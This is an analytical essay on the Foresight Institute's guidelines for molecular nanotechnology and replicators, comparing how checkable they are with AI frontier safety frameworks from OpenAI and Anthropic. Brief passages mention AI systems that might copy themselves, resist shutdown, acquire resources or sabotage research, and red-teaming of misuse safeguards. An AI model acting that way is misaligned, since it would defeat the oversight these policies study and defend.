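Critics disputed whether even the factory could be built. Drexler's chief critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are closed cages of carbon atoms. In a 2001 *Scientific American* article quoted by the Foresight Institute, Smalley wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". He argued that an assembler would need many fingers to control all the atoms in a chemical reaction, and that these fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit around the reaction. They would also be too sticky, because atoms would cling to them instead of going where the operator wanted.

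*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presented four letters between the two men. Drexler began by denying that he had ever proposed assemblers with fingers to grip individual atoms. He wrote that his assemblers would position whole reactive molecules and let them react, and that the atoms in each molecule would stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. He added that assemblers would not need fingers, just as enzymes and ribosomes do not.

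Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he said that the enzymes chemists know about work in water. Living things use them to make a wide variety of products, but not silicon crystals, steel, copper or titanium. He concluded that an assembler that used enzymes could not make a laser or a computer memory, and that one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

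Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift through a liquid until they meet. In what he called machine-phase chemistry, conveyors and positioning devices would bring them together, preventing most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. He claimed that suitable reactions could occur about a million times a second, as reliably as the switching in a computer. To build such factories, engineers would first use self-assembly to make simple molecular machines in liquid, which would give them some control over position for building better machines.

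Smalley was unconvinced. He wrote that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but usually the wrong one, just as pushing a boy and a girl together does not make them fall in love. He thought the list of reactions that would work reliably this way was bound to be "very, very short".

By the end of their debate, Drexler and Smalley disagreed mainly about how many useful reactions a machine can control by position alone, without a liquid or an enzyme. Only experiments could settle that, and very few had been done. At a debate in Nottingham in August 2005, published as *Nanotechnology: radical new science or plus ça change?*, David Forrest of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing described one from 1999. Two researchers at Cornell University picked up a single carbon monoxide molecule with the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope and bonded it to a single iron atom. This shows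 that positional chemistry is possible. Smalley could accept that and still hold that few useful reactions can be controlled this way, since the experiment demonstrated only one, at 13 degrees above absolute zero.

Both men also had reasons beyond chemistry to care about the answer. Smalley had campaigned for a national nanotechnology programme and thought that talk of the technology's dangers threatened public support for it. Drexler thought molecular manufacturing would be so powerful that failing to develop it would amount to unilateral disarmament.

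At Nottingham the physicist Richard Jones made a different objection, which accepts that molecular machines are possible. He agreed that living cells prove this, but denied that they prove Drexler's version. In a factory machine, as in a sixteenth-century mine pump, the parts obey Newton's law:

force = mass × acceleration

For a protein in warm water, mass hardly matters. Friction is large and water molecules strike it constantly from all sides, so the force on it is roughly

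force = friction coefficient × velocity + a random force

Drexler planned to resist this jostling with very stiff materials, whereas cells use floppy ones and exploit it. In a muscle, for example, the collisions change the shape of the molecules, which makes the muscle work. Jones thought the most advanced nanotechnology would copy these methods, and that a successful "nanobot" would look something like a bacterium. He limited the argument to warm, wet conditions and accepted that other designs might suit a cold vacuum. John Storrs Hall, of the company Nanorex, answered that cells also contain recognisable machinery. Bacteria have propellers and one common enzyme has a rotating shaft, while larger animals such as cats and dogs have no wheels. This suggested to him that mechanical engineering works especially well at very small sizes.

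If Jones was right, the closest models for safety rules were the existing rules for engineered organisms, and mutation was a central concern. If Drexler was right, rule writers needed to think about factories and what people would use them to make.

### What the National Research Council concluded

Drexler had asked for an independent review, and in a sense he got one through the 2003 act of Congress on nanotechnology research, which required a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in a review of the federal nanotechnology programme, answered that question and then addressed the broader question of building complex systems with molecular precision.

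In self-assembly, parts move about at random and stick together when they fit. The committee found that this already works for materials and for devices of moderate complexity. It does not work for very complex products because simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes. If one join in a million went wrong, a product with 10,000 joins would come out perfect about 99 per cent of the time, but one with ten million joins would do so only about once in 22,000 attempts. Cells and factories avoid this problem by removing bad parts as they go.

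The committee took neither side on molecular manufacturing. To make large objects, the proposed machinery would need a very low error rate, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency. The committee noted that Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but that many of the underlying ideas had not been demonstrated in a laboratory. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it. The committee concluded that the range of possible reactions, the error rates, the speed and the efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 writings on space travel by rocket, which was later achieved, and to current studies of space elevators, which have not been built. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. The Foresight Institute's *National academies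 nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* emphasised that recommendation.

Detailed safety rules would depend on the quantities that determine what a nanofactory could make and how often it would go wrong, but the committee could not predict those quantities.

As of 2026 there is no public sign of a working nanofactory or of an artificial replicator of the kind the guidelines describe. Jacobstein wrote two decades ago, in 2006, that productive nanosystems might take over a decade to develop. Researchers have made progress on some of the routes that Drexler listed in 2003. David Baker, for example, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins on a computer. But such proteins generally work in water, as natural ones do, so they do not settle Smalley's question about dry chemistry. The committee calculated that chip-making, another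 route, would reach atomic precision in about 40 years, around 2046, if the smallest features on a chip kept halving every five years. It warned that many unpredictable factors could change this. A chip with atom-sized features would also still not be a factory. The long wait counts against the early forecasts, but it does not show whether Drexler or Smalley was right about the chemistry.

### The nanomaterials that arrived instead

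Drexler introduced the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s for machines that build with atomic precision, and was surprised when it came to cover "a wide range of almost unrelated research fields". By 2005 the federal programme's definition began with materials that measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and Jacobstein remarked that most of chemistry would qualify by size alone. According to the Foresight Institute, the group that drew up terms for the International Organization for Standardization included "nanosystems" in the hierarchy, then postponed work on that branch until it could recruit people who understood it.

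The products on sale were engineered nanomaterials, such as carbon nanotubes and fine particles for coatings. They do not copy themselves or follow instructions. The main worry is toxicity, because very small particles can enter the body and may behave differently there than larger pieces of the same substance.

There was little evidence for this when Jacobstein wrote version 6. The National Research Council's *Responsible Development of Nanotechnology* (2006) describes two of the most influential experiments, by Lam and colleagues on mice and by Warheit and colleagues on rats. Both teams put single-walled carbon nanotubes into the animals' windpipes and found toxic effects unlike those of ordinary fine particles such as carbon black. The results are hard to generalise because Lam's team used three kinds of nanotube with different metal residues, and Warheit's team used soot that was 30 to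 40 per cent amorphous carbon, with some nickel and cobalt. Animals may also respond differently from people. Publications on the toxicity of ordinary ultrafine particles outnumbered those on engineered ones by about 100 to 1, and the committee warned that data on one kind could not easily be applied to the other.

Version 3.7 would have been of little use to a company making such particles. Read strictly, it does not cover the company, because making nanotubes in an electric arc is not programming matter with molecular precision.

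If the company decided to follow the guidelines anyway, two of the 21 clauses would bear directly on toxicity. One calls for developers to consider the environmental consequences of their technology systematically. The other calls for "due regard to existing principles of ecological and public health", which is sensible, but those principles came from experience with other materials.

Eight more clauses could apply without giving any guidance on toxicity. They cover professional guidelines, access to products, legal liability, market penalties for ignoring the rules, international misuse, clear regulation, self-regulation and the security of designs. The access clause might even do harm, because it leaves products unrestricted unless they threaten global security, so it would not restrict a toxic sunblock.

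The other eleven do not apply to particles. They cover replicators, evolution, copied information, traceability, audit trails, mutation, two kinds of encryption, the sharing of manufacturing capability and, in two places, built-in safety mechanisms. A particle has no blueprint to encrypt and needs no artificial fuel. The company would comply fully with the ban on replication in nature even if its workers were breathing in the product.

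Version 4 was much more useful here. One item gives carbon nanotubes as an example and calls for special hygiene controls against inhalation and absorption. These materials were on the market by 2004, so this part of the guidelines was no longer pre-emptive. Government agencies were also taking an interest, and by 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency was discussing a voluntary reporting scheme.

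### Describing a device, an ability or a harm

The guidelines describe their targets in three ways. Some clauses describe a device, such as a machine that carries its own blueprint. Others describe an ability, such as replicating in a natural environment, or a harm, such as damage to public health. The table applies one description of each kind to four things, including two imaginary machines invented to test the descriptions.

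| | Device: contains fabrication machinery and its own instructions | Ability: can copy itself in nature | Harm: may damage health or the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon nanotube powder | No | No | Possibly |
| Desktop factory that stores its own design | Yes | No | Depends on what people make |
| Machine that feeds on plants and gets its instructions by radio | No | Yes, while someone transmits | Yes |
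| Autonomous foraging replicator | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three work for the foraging replicator, the machine the drafters had in mind, but fail when the technology takes another form.

A rule that describes a device is the easiest kind to check, because an inspector can open the machine and look for the blueprint. It also goes out of date the fastest. In this case, the rule covers a harmless factory but misses a dangerous machine that receives its instructions from someone else.

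A rule that names an ability can still apply when the design changes. The ban on copying in nature would cover an artificial replicator whether it was made of diamond or protein, and whether Drexler or Jones was right about the engineering. AI companies describe their capability thresholds in a similar way. But someone has to find out whether the machine has the ability, and releasing a replicator to test it would be unsafe. A product can also be harmful without having any special ability, as the nanotubes show. Other abilities are too general to be a good target for a rule. A productive nanosystem could use the same manufacturing ability to make parts for a spacecraft or a weapon.

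A rule that describes a harm can cover the widest range of technologies. The public health clause in version 3.7 of the Foresight guidelines was meant for diamond-like products that would not break down in the environment, but it also makes sense for nanotubes. Freitas wanted regulators to sort the products of molecular manufacturing by risk, as they do with fireworks and explosives: anyone can buy a highway flare, only licensed professionals can use some skyrockets, and treaties limit nuclear weapons to a few countries. But people already knew what flares and bombs do when they made those distinctions.

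Without such knowledge, people applying a rule about harm may rely on what is known about the most similar familiar substance. At a 2005 meeting recorded in the National Research Council's *Workshop Proceedings* (2006), Vicki Colvin of Rice University said that buyers of carbon-60, the best-known fullerene, received a safety sheet describing elemental carbon and carbon black as "nuisance dust", although carbon-60 differs from both. Better rules would have needed better tests, which were not ready. In October 2005 a group of leading toxicologists published advice on screening nanomaterials for health effects, but they had too little data to give laboratories a detailed procedure and could offer only elements of a strategy.

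## Wording rules so that compliance can be checked

An inspector visiting a laboratory has to know what to examine and which results would count as a breach. Most clauses in version 3.7 of the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* specify neither. Only two of the 21 clauses contain the word "must". One bans replicators that can copy themselves in nature, and the other concerns legal liability for misuse, which legislators and courts would have to impose. Most of the others use "should", and three of those add "if possible" or "whenever possible".

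### Outcomes, designs and exhortations

A rule can state the result developers must achieve, prescribe how they should build a device, or urge them to behave well. Three of the clauses state a result, five prescribe a design and thirteen are exhortations. The sorting takes some judgement. The clause on "systematic security measures", for instance, counts here as an exhortation because it names no particular measure. The table gives two examples of each kind.

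| Clause in version 3.7 | Kind | What an inspector could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment | Outcome | Copies made in sealed samples of soil, water or plants |
| Replicated information should be error free | Outcome | Differences between the original blueprint and the copies |
| A device that carries its own blueprint should encrypt it | Design | What a copying error does to the decoded blueprint |
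| Replication systems should generate audit trails | Design | Whether the log has an entry for every copy |
| Evolution within a self-replicating manufacturing system is discouraged | Exhortation | Nothing definite |
| Developers should attempt to consider environmental consequences systematically | Exhortation | At most, whether a written assessment exists |

The clause discouraging evolution does not specify who should discourage it or what happens if the machines evolve anyway. A company could comply fully by posting a warning notice, even if its machines changed from one generation to the next. General advice like this may still be worth writing when nobody knows enough to be precise, and some of it is easy to make more specific. For example, if developers had to publish an environmental assessment before building a prototype, an inspector could at least ask to see it.

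Audit trails are easier to check, because an inspector can compare the log with the number of devices. But the Foresight guidelines do not specify which events the log should record, or where a device too small to see would store it.

The ban on copying in nature is harder to check, because an inspector would have to show that a device cannot copy itself there. The safest method would be to put devices into sealed samples of natural material and wait. As a statistical rule of thumb, if an event never happens in n independent trials, its chance per trial is below 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. Three thousand samples without a single copy would therefore put the chance below one in a thousand. That limit would be too weak if a trillion devices were in use. Even a chance of one in a billion per device would then mean about a thousand devices copying themselves in nature, and an inspector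 would need three billion samples without a copy to support that figure.

Version 4 of the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* made compliance easier to check. Jacobstein kept the required outcome but specified a mechanism for it. Any replicators were to have "absolute requirements", such as special materials or exotic energy sources, that exist only where people deliberately provide them. An inspector can withdraw each one in turn and see whether copying stops. This takes far fewer trials, although somebody still has to show that there is no natural substitute for what was withdrawn.

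### How rare a copying error has to be

The guideline "Any replicated information should be error free" sets no permitted error rate, despite its seemingly precise wording. No physical copying process is perfect, so a strict inspector would fail every machine, and a lenient one would have no threshold to apply. Some invented round numbers show how low the permitted rate would have to be.

Suppose a device's blueprint has 10⁹ (a billion) bits, and the device has a 10⁻¹² chance (one in a trillion) of miscopying each bit. The expected number of errors in one copy is

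10⁹ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻³

so about one copy in 1,000 is faulty. Now let one device double 40 times. The result is 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹², devices, and all but one of them are copies. The expected number of copies with a fresh mistake is

1.1 × 10¹² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁹

or about a billion. More devices than that would carry a mistake, because a faulty device that still works passes its fault on. If faulty devices copy themselves as fast as sound ones, about 2 per cent of the final population, or 22 billion devices, have at least one error.

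To expect fewer than one faulty copy in the whole population, the error rate per bit has to be below

1 ÷ (1.1 × 10¹² × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻²¹

which is a billion times better than the rate assumed at the start. Even at that rate there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one faulty copy. Reducing the chance to 1 per cent takes an error rate near 10⁻²³.

Nobody could confirm such a rate by counting errors. By the same rule of thumb, an inspector would have to read about 3 × 10²¹ bits without finding an error to show that the rate is below 10⁻²¹. That is three trillion complete blueprints, but the whole population has only 1.1 trillion.

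Engineers would probably let the errors happen and detect them afterwards. Each device could store a check value, a short number computed from the entire blueprint, and not start if the blueprint no longer matches it. With a 64-bit check value that behaves like a random number, a damaged blueprint passes about once in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ attempts. Of the billion faulty copies, the expected number that pass is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. The copying would be no more accurate and would still break the clause as written, but almost no device would run on a damaged blueprint, which is what matters for safety. No item in version 4 requires error-free copying.

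### What encryption does to an error

A fault in the machinery might disable a check that relies on a check value. The encryption clause is meant to avoid this weakness, because any copying error should "randomize" the blueprint and so destroy it without a separate check.

Not all encryption works this way. In counter mode, a common method, the computer uses a key to generate a long string of random-looking bits and flips each bit of the message wherever that string has a 1. For example, if the message is 10110010 and the string is 01101100, the stored version is 11011110. If a copying error changes the last stored bit to 1, the device decodes 10110011, so the mutation changes only one bit of the original message.

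Other methods encrypt a message in blocks, often of 128 bits. An error then scrambles one block and, in some versions, also changes a single bit in the next. The rest of the nearly eight million blocks in a billion-bit blueprint decode correctly. The faulty copy might not work, or it might work but carry a larger mutation than before. To satisfy the clause, an engineer needs either a cipher that treats the whole blueprint as one block, so that a single wrong bit changes about half of the decoded bits, or an integrity check such as the check value.

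The Foresight guidelines state the intended effect, so a device that used counter mode would break the rule. But a hurried designer might notice only the word "encrypt". The next clause makes this mistake more likely, because it recommends encrypted instruction sets to discourage "irresponsible proliferation and piracy" without mentioning errors. That purpose requires only secrecy, which counter mode provides.

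Freeman Dyson saw another purpose for encryption, which was to prevent hijacking. Freitas and Merkle quote him calling this the most interesting idea in the guidelines. He wondered whether cells had evolved something similar to stop viruses from taking over their genes. To resist hijacking, a device needs authentication, a way to confirm that its instructions come from the right source. An engineer can provide secrecy without authentication, and can provide either without making errors spread. The drafters used the single word "encryption" even though different clauses need it for different purposes.

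Jacobstein's wording in version 4 is better because it specifies an outcome, whereas the 2000 wording was only an exhortation. Any replicators are to be "incapable of evolutionary change". Jacobstein now gives a blueprint in which any copying error destroys the decoded information only as an example of how to achieve this, and calls it "encoded" instead of encrypted. Engineers could test such a design in a computer before building it, by damaging the stored blueprint one random bit at a time and counting how often the decoded result still described a machine that could copy itself.

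### Naming the method too early

The encryption clause shows what can go wrong when people specify a method before they have seen the device. A designer who used a check value instead of encryption would break the rule despite achieving the drafters' aim, and one who chose the wrong cipher could appear to comply without achieving it. The requirement may also remain when the reason for it no longer applies. A desktop factory that cannot move or feed itself could hardly evolve in the wild, but it would still have to encrypt its blueprint.

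Prescribing methods still has an advantage, because compliance is easier to check. An inspector can find out in an afternoon whether a blueprint is encrypted, but might never be able to prove that a machine cannot evolve.

Anthropic met the same problem when it wrote rules for testing AI models. Its first policy, in September 2023, specified how often to run the tests, which placeholder tasks to use and how large a safety margin to leave. A year later the company reviewed its compliance, and Anthropic (2026) still publishes the resulting list of lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It had replaced some placeholder tasks with others it considered better. In one field, its tests were not designed to establish the required margin, a sixfold increase in scale, because available techniques could not predict it with confidence. Anthropic judged that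 all the lapses posed minimal risk. It extended the interval to six months and decided its policies needed more flexibility.

This was a company's assessment of itself, but the lapses were visible because the first policy was specific enough to break. A guideline that only discourages evolution sets no deadline, so being three days late could not count as a breach.

Anthropic has since moved further from fixed methods. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on the tests or safeguards that future models will need. The policy instead recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that the risk is low. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is. An inspector can see whether an argument exists, but judging its strength takes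 expertise and invites dispute.

Version 4 suggests, as a middle course, making the outcome the rule and giving one method as an example, but it has no test that any alternative method would have to pass. With such a test, engineers could adopt a better method without waiting for someone to rewrite the rule.

### Scores from 0 to 5

Jacobstein also tried to make compliance visible through the scorecards, which he introduced in version 4 and kept in version 6. In version 4, the scorecards for professionals and industry have eight items each, and the one for governments has eleven. Users rate themselves on each item from 0 (no compliance) to 5 (high compliance). Most items are now statements in the present tense, such as "Molecular manufacturing system designs make no use of self-replicating machines". It is easier to judge whether such a statement is true than to judge a rule worded with "should".

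Jacobstein took the idea for the scorecards from quality programmes such as six sigma, where he saw self-assessment becoming standard practice. A factory in a six sigma programme counts its defects, usually with a target of about 3.4 per million opportunities, but users of the scorecards had nothing to count. Jacobstein did not describe what earns a 1, 2, 3 or 4, so two honest people could score the same laboratory differently. Some items, such as the requirement that a replicator be incapable of evolution, are either met or not, and it is hard to say what 3 out of 5 would mean for them.

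Adding up the points makes matters worse. A company that scores 5 on seven of the industry items and 0 on the item about replication in nature gets 35 out of 40. A company that scores 4 on all eight items gets only 32, although it is much safer.

The total also depends on how a company treats items that do not apply to it. Seven of the eight industry items are about molecular manufacturing or self-replicating machines, and a company that makes carbon nanotubes has neither. If it awards itself 5 points for each of the seven, it scores at least 35, whether or not it has adequate dust filters. If it gives itself 0 for them, it can score at most 5.

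The card could fix both faults by counting a failure on the most dangerous items as an overall failure and by describing each score. On the evolution item, for example, a company might earn 2 points for specifying a protection, 4 if the protection survived a million simulated errors, and 5 if an outside laboratory repeated the test. Jacobstein expected scoring to become more precise as discussion continued, but version 6 has the same scale with the same two labels at its ends.

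### The parts of an if-then commitment

AI rules have taken a different form. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Holden Karnofsky described promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards must be in place. If they are not ready, the developer delays deployment or further development.

Karnofsky argues that people can accept such a promise without first agreeing on how likely the danger is. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help a novice make a weapon gives up little by promising safeguards in case it does, while someone who expects it next year gets a plan in advance. No developer has to slow down over a danger that never appears. The if-then form also answers part of Nordmann's complaint about speculative ethics, because developers don't have to assume the capability exists until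 a test shows it. But if the test misses the capability, nobody applies the safeguards.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier safety frameworks in much the same way. It also describes a useful refinement from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which sets "yellow lines" as early warnings before the "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk, so that developers can strengthen protections before a model becomes too dangerous.

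A complete commitment has five parts: a threshold, a test, a safeguard, a deadline and a decision-maker. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has all five in its rule for the "High" level of biological and chemical capability. The table describes the April 2025 version, which OpenAI was rewriting in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

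| Part | OpenAI's rule | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | How much help is meaningful |
| Test | Automated evaluations, with deeper studies where needed | Which scores matter, and how to combine the evidence |
| Safeguard | Protections against misuse and theft that meet OpenAI's High standard | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
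| Deadline | Misuse protections before external deployment, security controls during development | When a model in development first needs the controls |
| Decision-maker | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group and with oversight by a board committee | Whether outsiders would agree |

"Counterfactual" means compared with what the novice could have done without the model. OpenAI's fixed baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A moving baseline could hide a large change. If each of ten successive models raised a novice's chance of success by three percentage points over the previous one, each increase might seem too small to cause alarm, but the total would be thirty points.

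The most direct test would give some novices the model and others the tools of 2021, then compare how far they got. OpenAI cannot do this with real weapons, so it relies on substitutes. Specialists have written evaluations for five stages of making a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. OpenAI decides in advance which score on an automated evaluation suggests the model may have reached the threshold. Its internal safety group can then ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or an outside assessment. The company tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request, and treats the result as a lower bound because users may later find ways to make the model more capable. The final decision also rests on what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment", so an outsider with all the scores could still reach a different conclusion.

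A more exact number would not necessarily make compliance easier to check. In 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed common capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, the company's chief scientist acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI had calculated its published values from internal code, so nobody outside the company could verify them.

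A test can also end without a clear answer. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold. A careful commitment needs a provision like this for unclear results.

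OpenAI lists three claims that a developer might try to establish about a safeguard: that malicious users cannot extract dangerous help, that monitoring would stop them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. It also plans to set a measure of effectiveness for each safeguard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, approved of these directions but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

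The deadline is the easiest part to check. OpenAI ties it to an event, the release of the model, so the rule works even though nobody knew when a model would reach the threshold. A calendar date suits work that can begin at once. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027 for building an internal method of getting around its own safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The method had to match everything found by the outsiders Anthropic pays to report such weaknesses, and the test was a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. A reader can check the date, but Anthropic itself judged whether its findings were more substantial than the outsiders' findings.

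Developers can also make a threshold clearer by defining its words. One threshold in Anthropic's policy covers models that could stand in for scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons. According to its footnotes, a "well-resourced team" might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, the "small number" of such experts means roughly hundreds, and the comparison is with the best AI models of 2023. The company revised this threshold in May 2026 to fit the feared scenario more closely.

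In April Anthropic had also corrected a reference to compressing two years of AI progress into one, after readers pointed out that it could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the rate of progress. Anthropic meant the rate of progress. The difference is large. In the policy's example, AI systems normally improve ninefold in a year by a combined measure of computing power and efficiency. Doubling that rate would produce an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a year, which doubling researchers' productivity might not produce.

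### A replicator rule with blanks

The ban on copying in nature can be put into the same form. One possible version is:

*If a device has built a working copy of itself, its developer must stop further copying outside sealed trials. In those trials the developer must withdraw each supplied input in turn and show that the device cannot replace it with any material on an agreed list of natural substances. No such device may leave the sealed laboratory until [name of body] has accepted the evidence.*

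The threshold is an ability the device has demonstrated, so the rule covers a machine that receives its instructions by radio as well as one that carries its own. A desktop factory would also cross the threshold, but should pass the trials easily because it stops when somebody unplugs it. The developer has to produce the evidence, and copying outside the trials remains forbidden if the results are unclear. OpenAI's framework has a similar default for models at its more dangerous "Critical" level, requiring a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. This provision became a practical matter when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach that level, in cybersecurity.

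The drafters could have written much of this in 2000 without knowing how a replicator works, though not the details.

A rule that refers to "a working copy" needs to specify how simple the parts must be. A machine that snaps together two ready-made halves of itself has copied itself in a trivial sense, and few people would want to quarantine it. But nobody can set this limit sensibly without knowing which parts would be available in nature.

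The list of natural substances depends on chemistry that Drexler and Smalley could not agree on. A protein machine might consume plants, while a diamond one might need a simple source of carbon. No one can test every natural substance, and a list that suits one machine could omit the only substance that matters for another.

The length of the trials is also unknown. Suppose a device copies itself every 1,000 seconds in the laboratory and ten thousand times more slowly in soil. Its first copy in soil would take about 116 days, so a month-long trial would end before any copy appeared. Forty doublings at that speed would still produce a trillion devices in less than thirteen years.

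"Sealed" is another blank, because the right wall or filter depends on the size of the device and on what can destroy it.

OpenAI handles some such gaps by keeping a separate list of abilities that it promises to research instead of covering with a full rule. One is an AI system's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. OpenAI considers its account of how this would cause severe harm too immature to set a threshold. Version 3.7 calls for further research in several places but doesn't assign it to anyone. The Monterey group could have kept a similar list of its open questions, with a person responsible for each and a date for reviewing the answers.

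The name of the body is the only blank that can be filled in without knowing any chemistry. To name one, the drafters would have needed an organisation willing to examine the evidence and a developer prepared to wait for its answer.

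## Finding someone for the rules to address

The Monterey group hoped that whoever paid for the research would enforce the guidelines. In version 6, Jacobstein writes that the aim is for organisations that sponsor nanotechnology projects to adopt them. A sponsor can make compliance a condition of funding, so rule-makers don't have to persuade laboratories one at a time.

Their model was the set of rules on recombinant DNA from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. Laboratories that took NIH money had to follow the rules, and Jacobstein points out that privately funded laboratories also kept submitting their experiments for review voluntarily. But the NIH was already paying for recombinant DNA experiments, and the biologists knew they were doing them. The Foresight Institute controlled no comparable budget, and hardly any scientists thought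 they were working on molecular nanotechnology (MNT).

Jacobstein admits that talk of long-term risks and regulation made acceptance difficult, but he does not say which organisations held back or whether anyone formally asked them to sign.

### Scientists, companies and funders

Most people who called their work nanotechnology had no reason to think the guidelines applied to them. The philosopher George Khushf reports in *The Ethics of Nanotechnology* (2004) that many scientists regarded Drexler's molecular assemblers as science fiction. Some researchers had relabeled their projects as nanotechnology to qualify for federal funding, which reached $774 million in 2003, but a chemist who did this was still making catalysts or drugs.

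Such a chemist had a reason not to sign, even though keeping every promise about replicators would have required no changes in the laboratory. Signing would have linked ordinary chemistry with gray goo while public funding was growing quickly.

Companies were in much the same position. At a March 2005 workshop recorded in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), Carol Henry of the American chemical industry's trade association cited an official estimate that 750 to 800 US-based companies were involved in nanotechnology. Khushf knew of only one company with the stated goal of building assemblers, Zyvex, and he observed that even it was changing its idea of what that meant.

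No single trade association could sign on behalf of the others. In the highlights of the EPA's *July 2006 Symposium on Nanotechnology and the Environment* (2006), the lawyer Mark Greenwood describes nanotechnology as "not really an industry" but a set of technologies that many industries can use. Those industries often had safety rules already. At the March workshop, for example, a speaker from the paper industry said the industry was considering whether to adapt its existing guidelines.

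That left the funders. Von Ehr, the head of Zyvex, had suggested that they demand a pledge of adherence before paying for advanced work. The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), the federal programme established in 2000, coordinates research but does not itself award grants, according to the National Research Council. The demand would therefore have had to come from the agencies that did, such as the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense.

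Those agencies were under pressure both to develop nanotechnology quickly and to attend to society's concerns about it. Fisher and Mahajan (2006) argue in *Contradictory intent?* that the 2003 act on nanotechnology research left this conflict unresolved. A pledge about replicators would have helped with the concerns, but it would also have shown the public that a government agency took replicators seriously.

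### The approaches to Washington

Merkle first took the draft to Congress, attaching it to his testimony before a House subcommittee on 22 June 1999, four months after the Monterey workshop. *White House and Congress Show Support for Nanotechnology* (1999), a news report from the American Institute of Physics, says the four witnesses talked about the field's promise and its need for money, but does not mention safety rules. Merkle compared the effort required to the development of nuclear weapons or lunar rockets, and called government funding "essential and appropriate". Smalley, another witness, said that a private investor would be "a fool" to start a company when a product might be 10 or 20 years away.

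The hearing was a success for nanotechnology. The subcommittee's chairman promised that the members who had heard the testimony would be "flag bearers" for the field, and the Foresight Institute's *Historical Interest* says the hearing helped solidify support for the NNI. The programme soon received about $500 million a year, but there is no sign that anyone made following the guidelines a condition of the funding.

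In hindsight, this was the best time to ask for a funding condition, because nobody yet had a grant to lose. But the drafters had not agreed that the text was ready to publish, so Merkle could hardly have asked Congress to impose it.

Christine Peterson, the Foresight Institute's president, testified at another House hearing, held by the Science Committee in April 2003. House staff mentioned the guidelines when they introduced her in the hearing papers. A summary of the hearing lists self-replicating systems among the dangers that witnesses named, though the witnesses did not expect such systems until well into the future.

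The act that Congress passed later that year came closer to the guidelines' subject. It ordered the National Research Council to study whether nanotechnology needed "standards, guidelines, or strategies" for responsible development. The text, published on govinfo, lists the topics to cover, beginning with self-replicating machines and their release into nature, and including encryption. The act did not require anyone to follow such rules, which the Monterey group had started writing four years earlier.

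The National Research Council held two workshops in early 2005. In February, Jacobstein discussed revised versions of the guidelines at the workshop on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The resulting chapter, by a council committee, does not mention the guidelines. The committee could not say whether the machines would work, so it was in no position to recommend rules for their design.

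The March workshop was about standards and guidelines, so it was the more natural place for the Foresight guidelines. None of the sixteen speakers came from the institute. They talked about the toxicity of particles, measurement standards, military ethics, human enhancement and public opinion. The reading list in the National Research Council proceedings omits the guidelines, though it includes Joy's article, the paper by Phoenix and Drexler, two works by Reynolds and even *Prey*, Michael Crichton's novel about a runaway swarm of tiny machines.

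Public opinion gave the organisers little reason to spend more time on replicators. One speaker, Dietram Scheufele, had surveyed 706 people in 2004 and found them most worried about losing their privacy and least worried about self-replicating robots. The Foresight Institute also had other priorities, and when the council's report came out, it told readers that the most important part was the review of molecular self-assembly and molecular manufacturing.

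The last approach was to the Senate. On 6 April 2006 David Forrest, a research associate of the institute, referred to the guidelines in a presentation at a meeting on nanotechnology held by the Committee on Environment and Public Works. The institute had released version 6 of the guidelines the same day, so few people at the meeting can have read it. *Foresight nanotech R&D guidelines*, a blog post signed "Christine", announced the release and said it came "just in time" for his talk.

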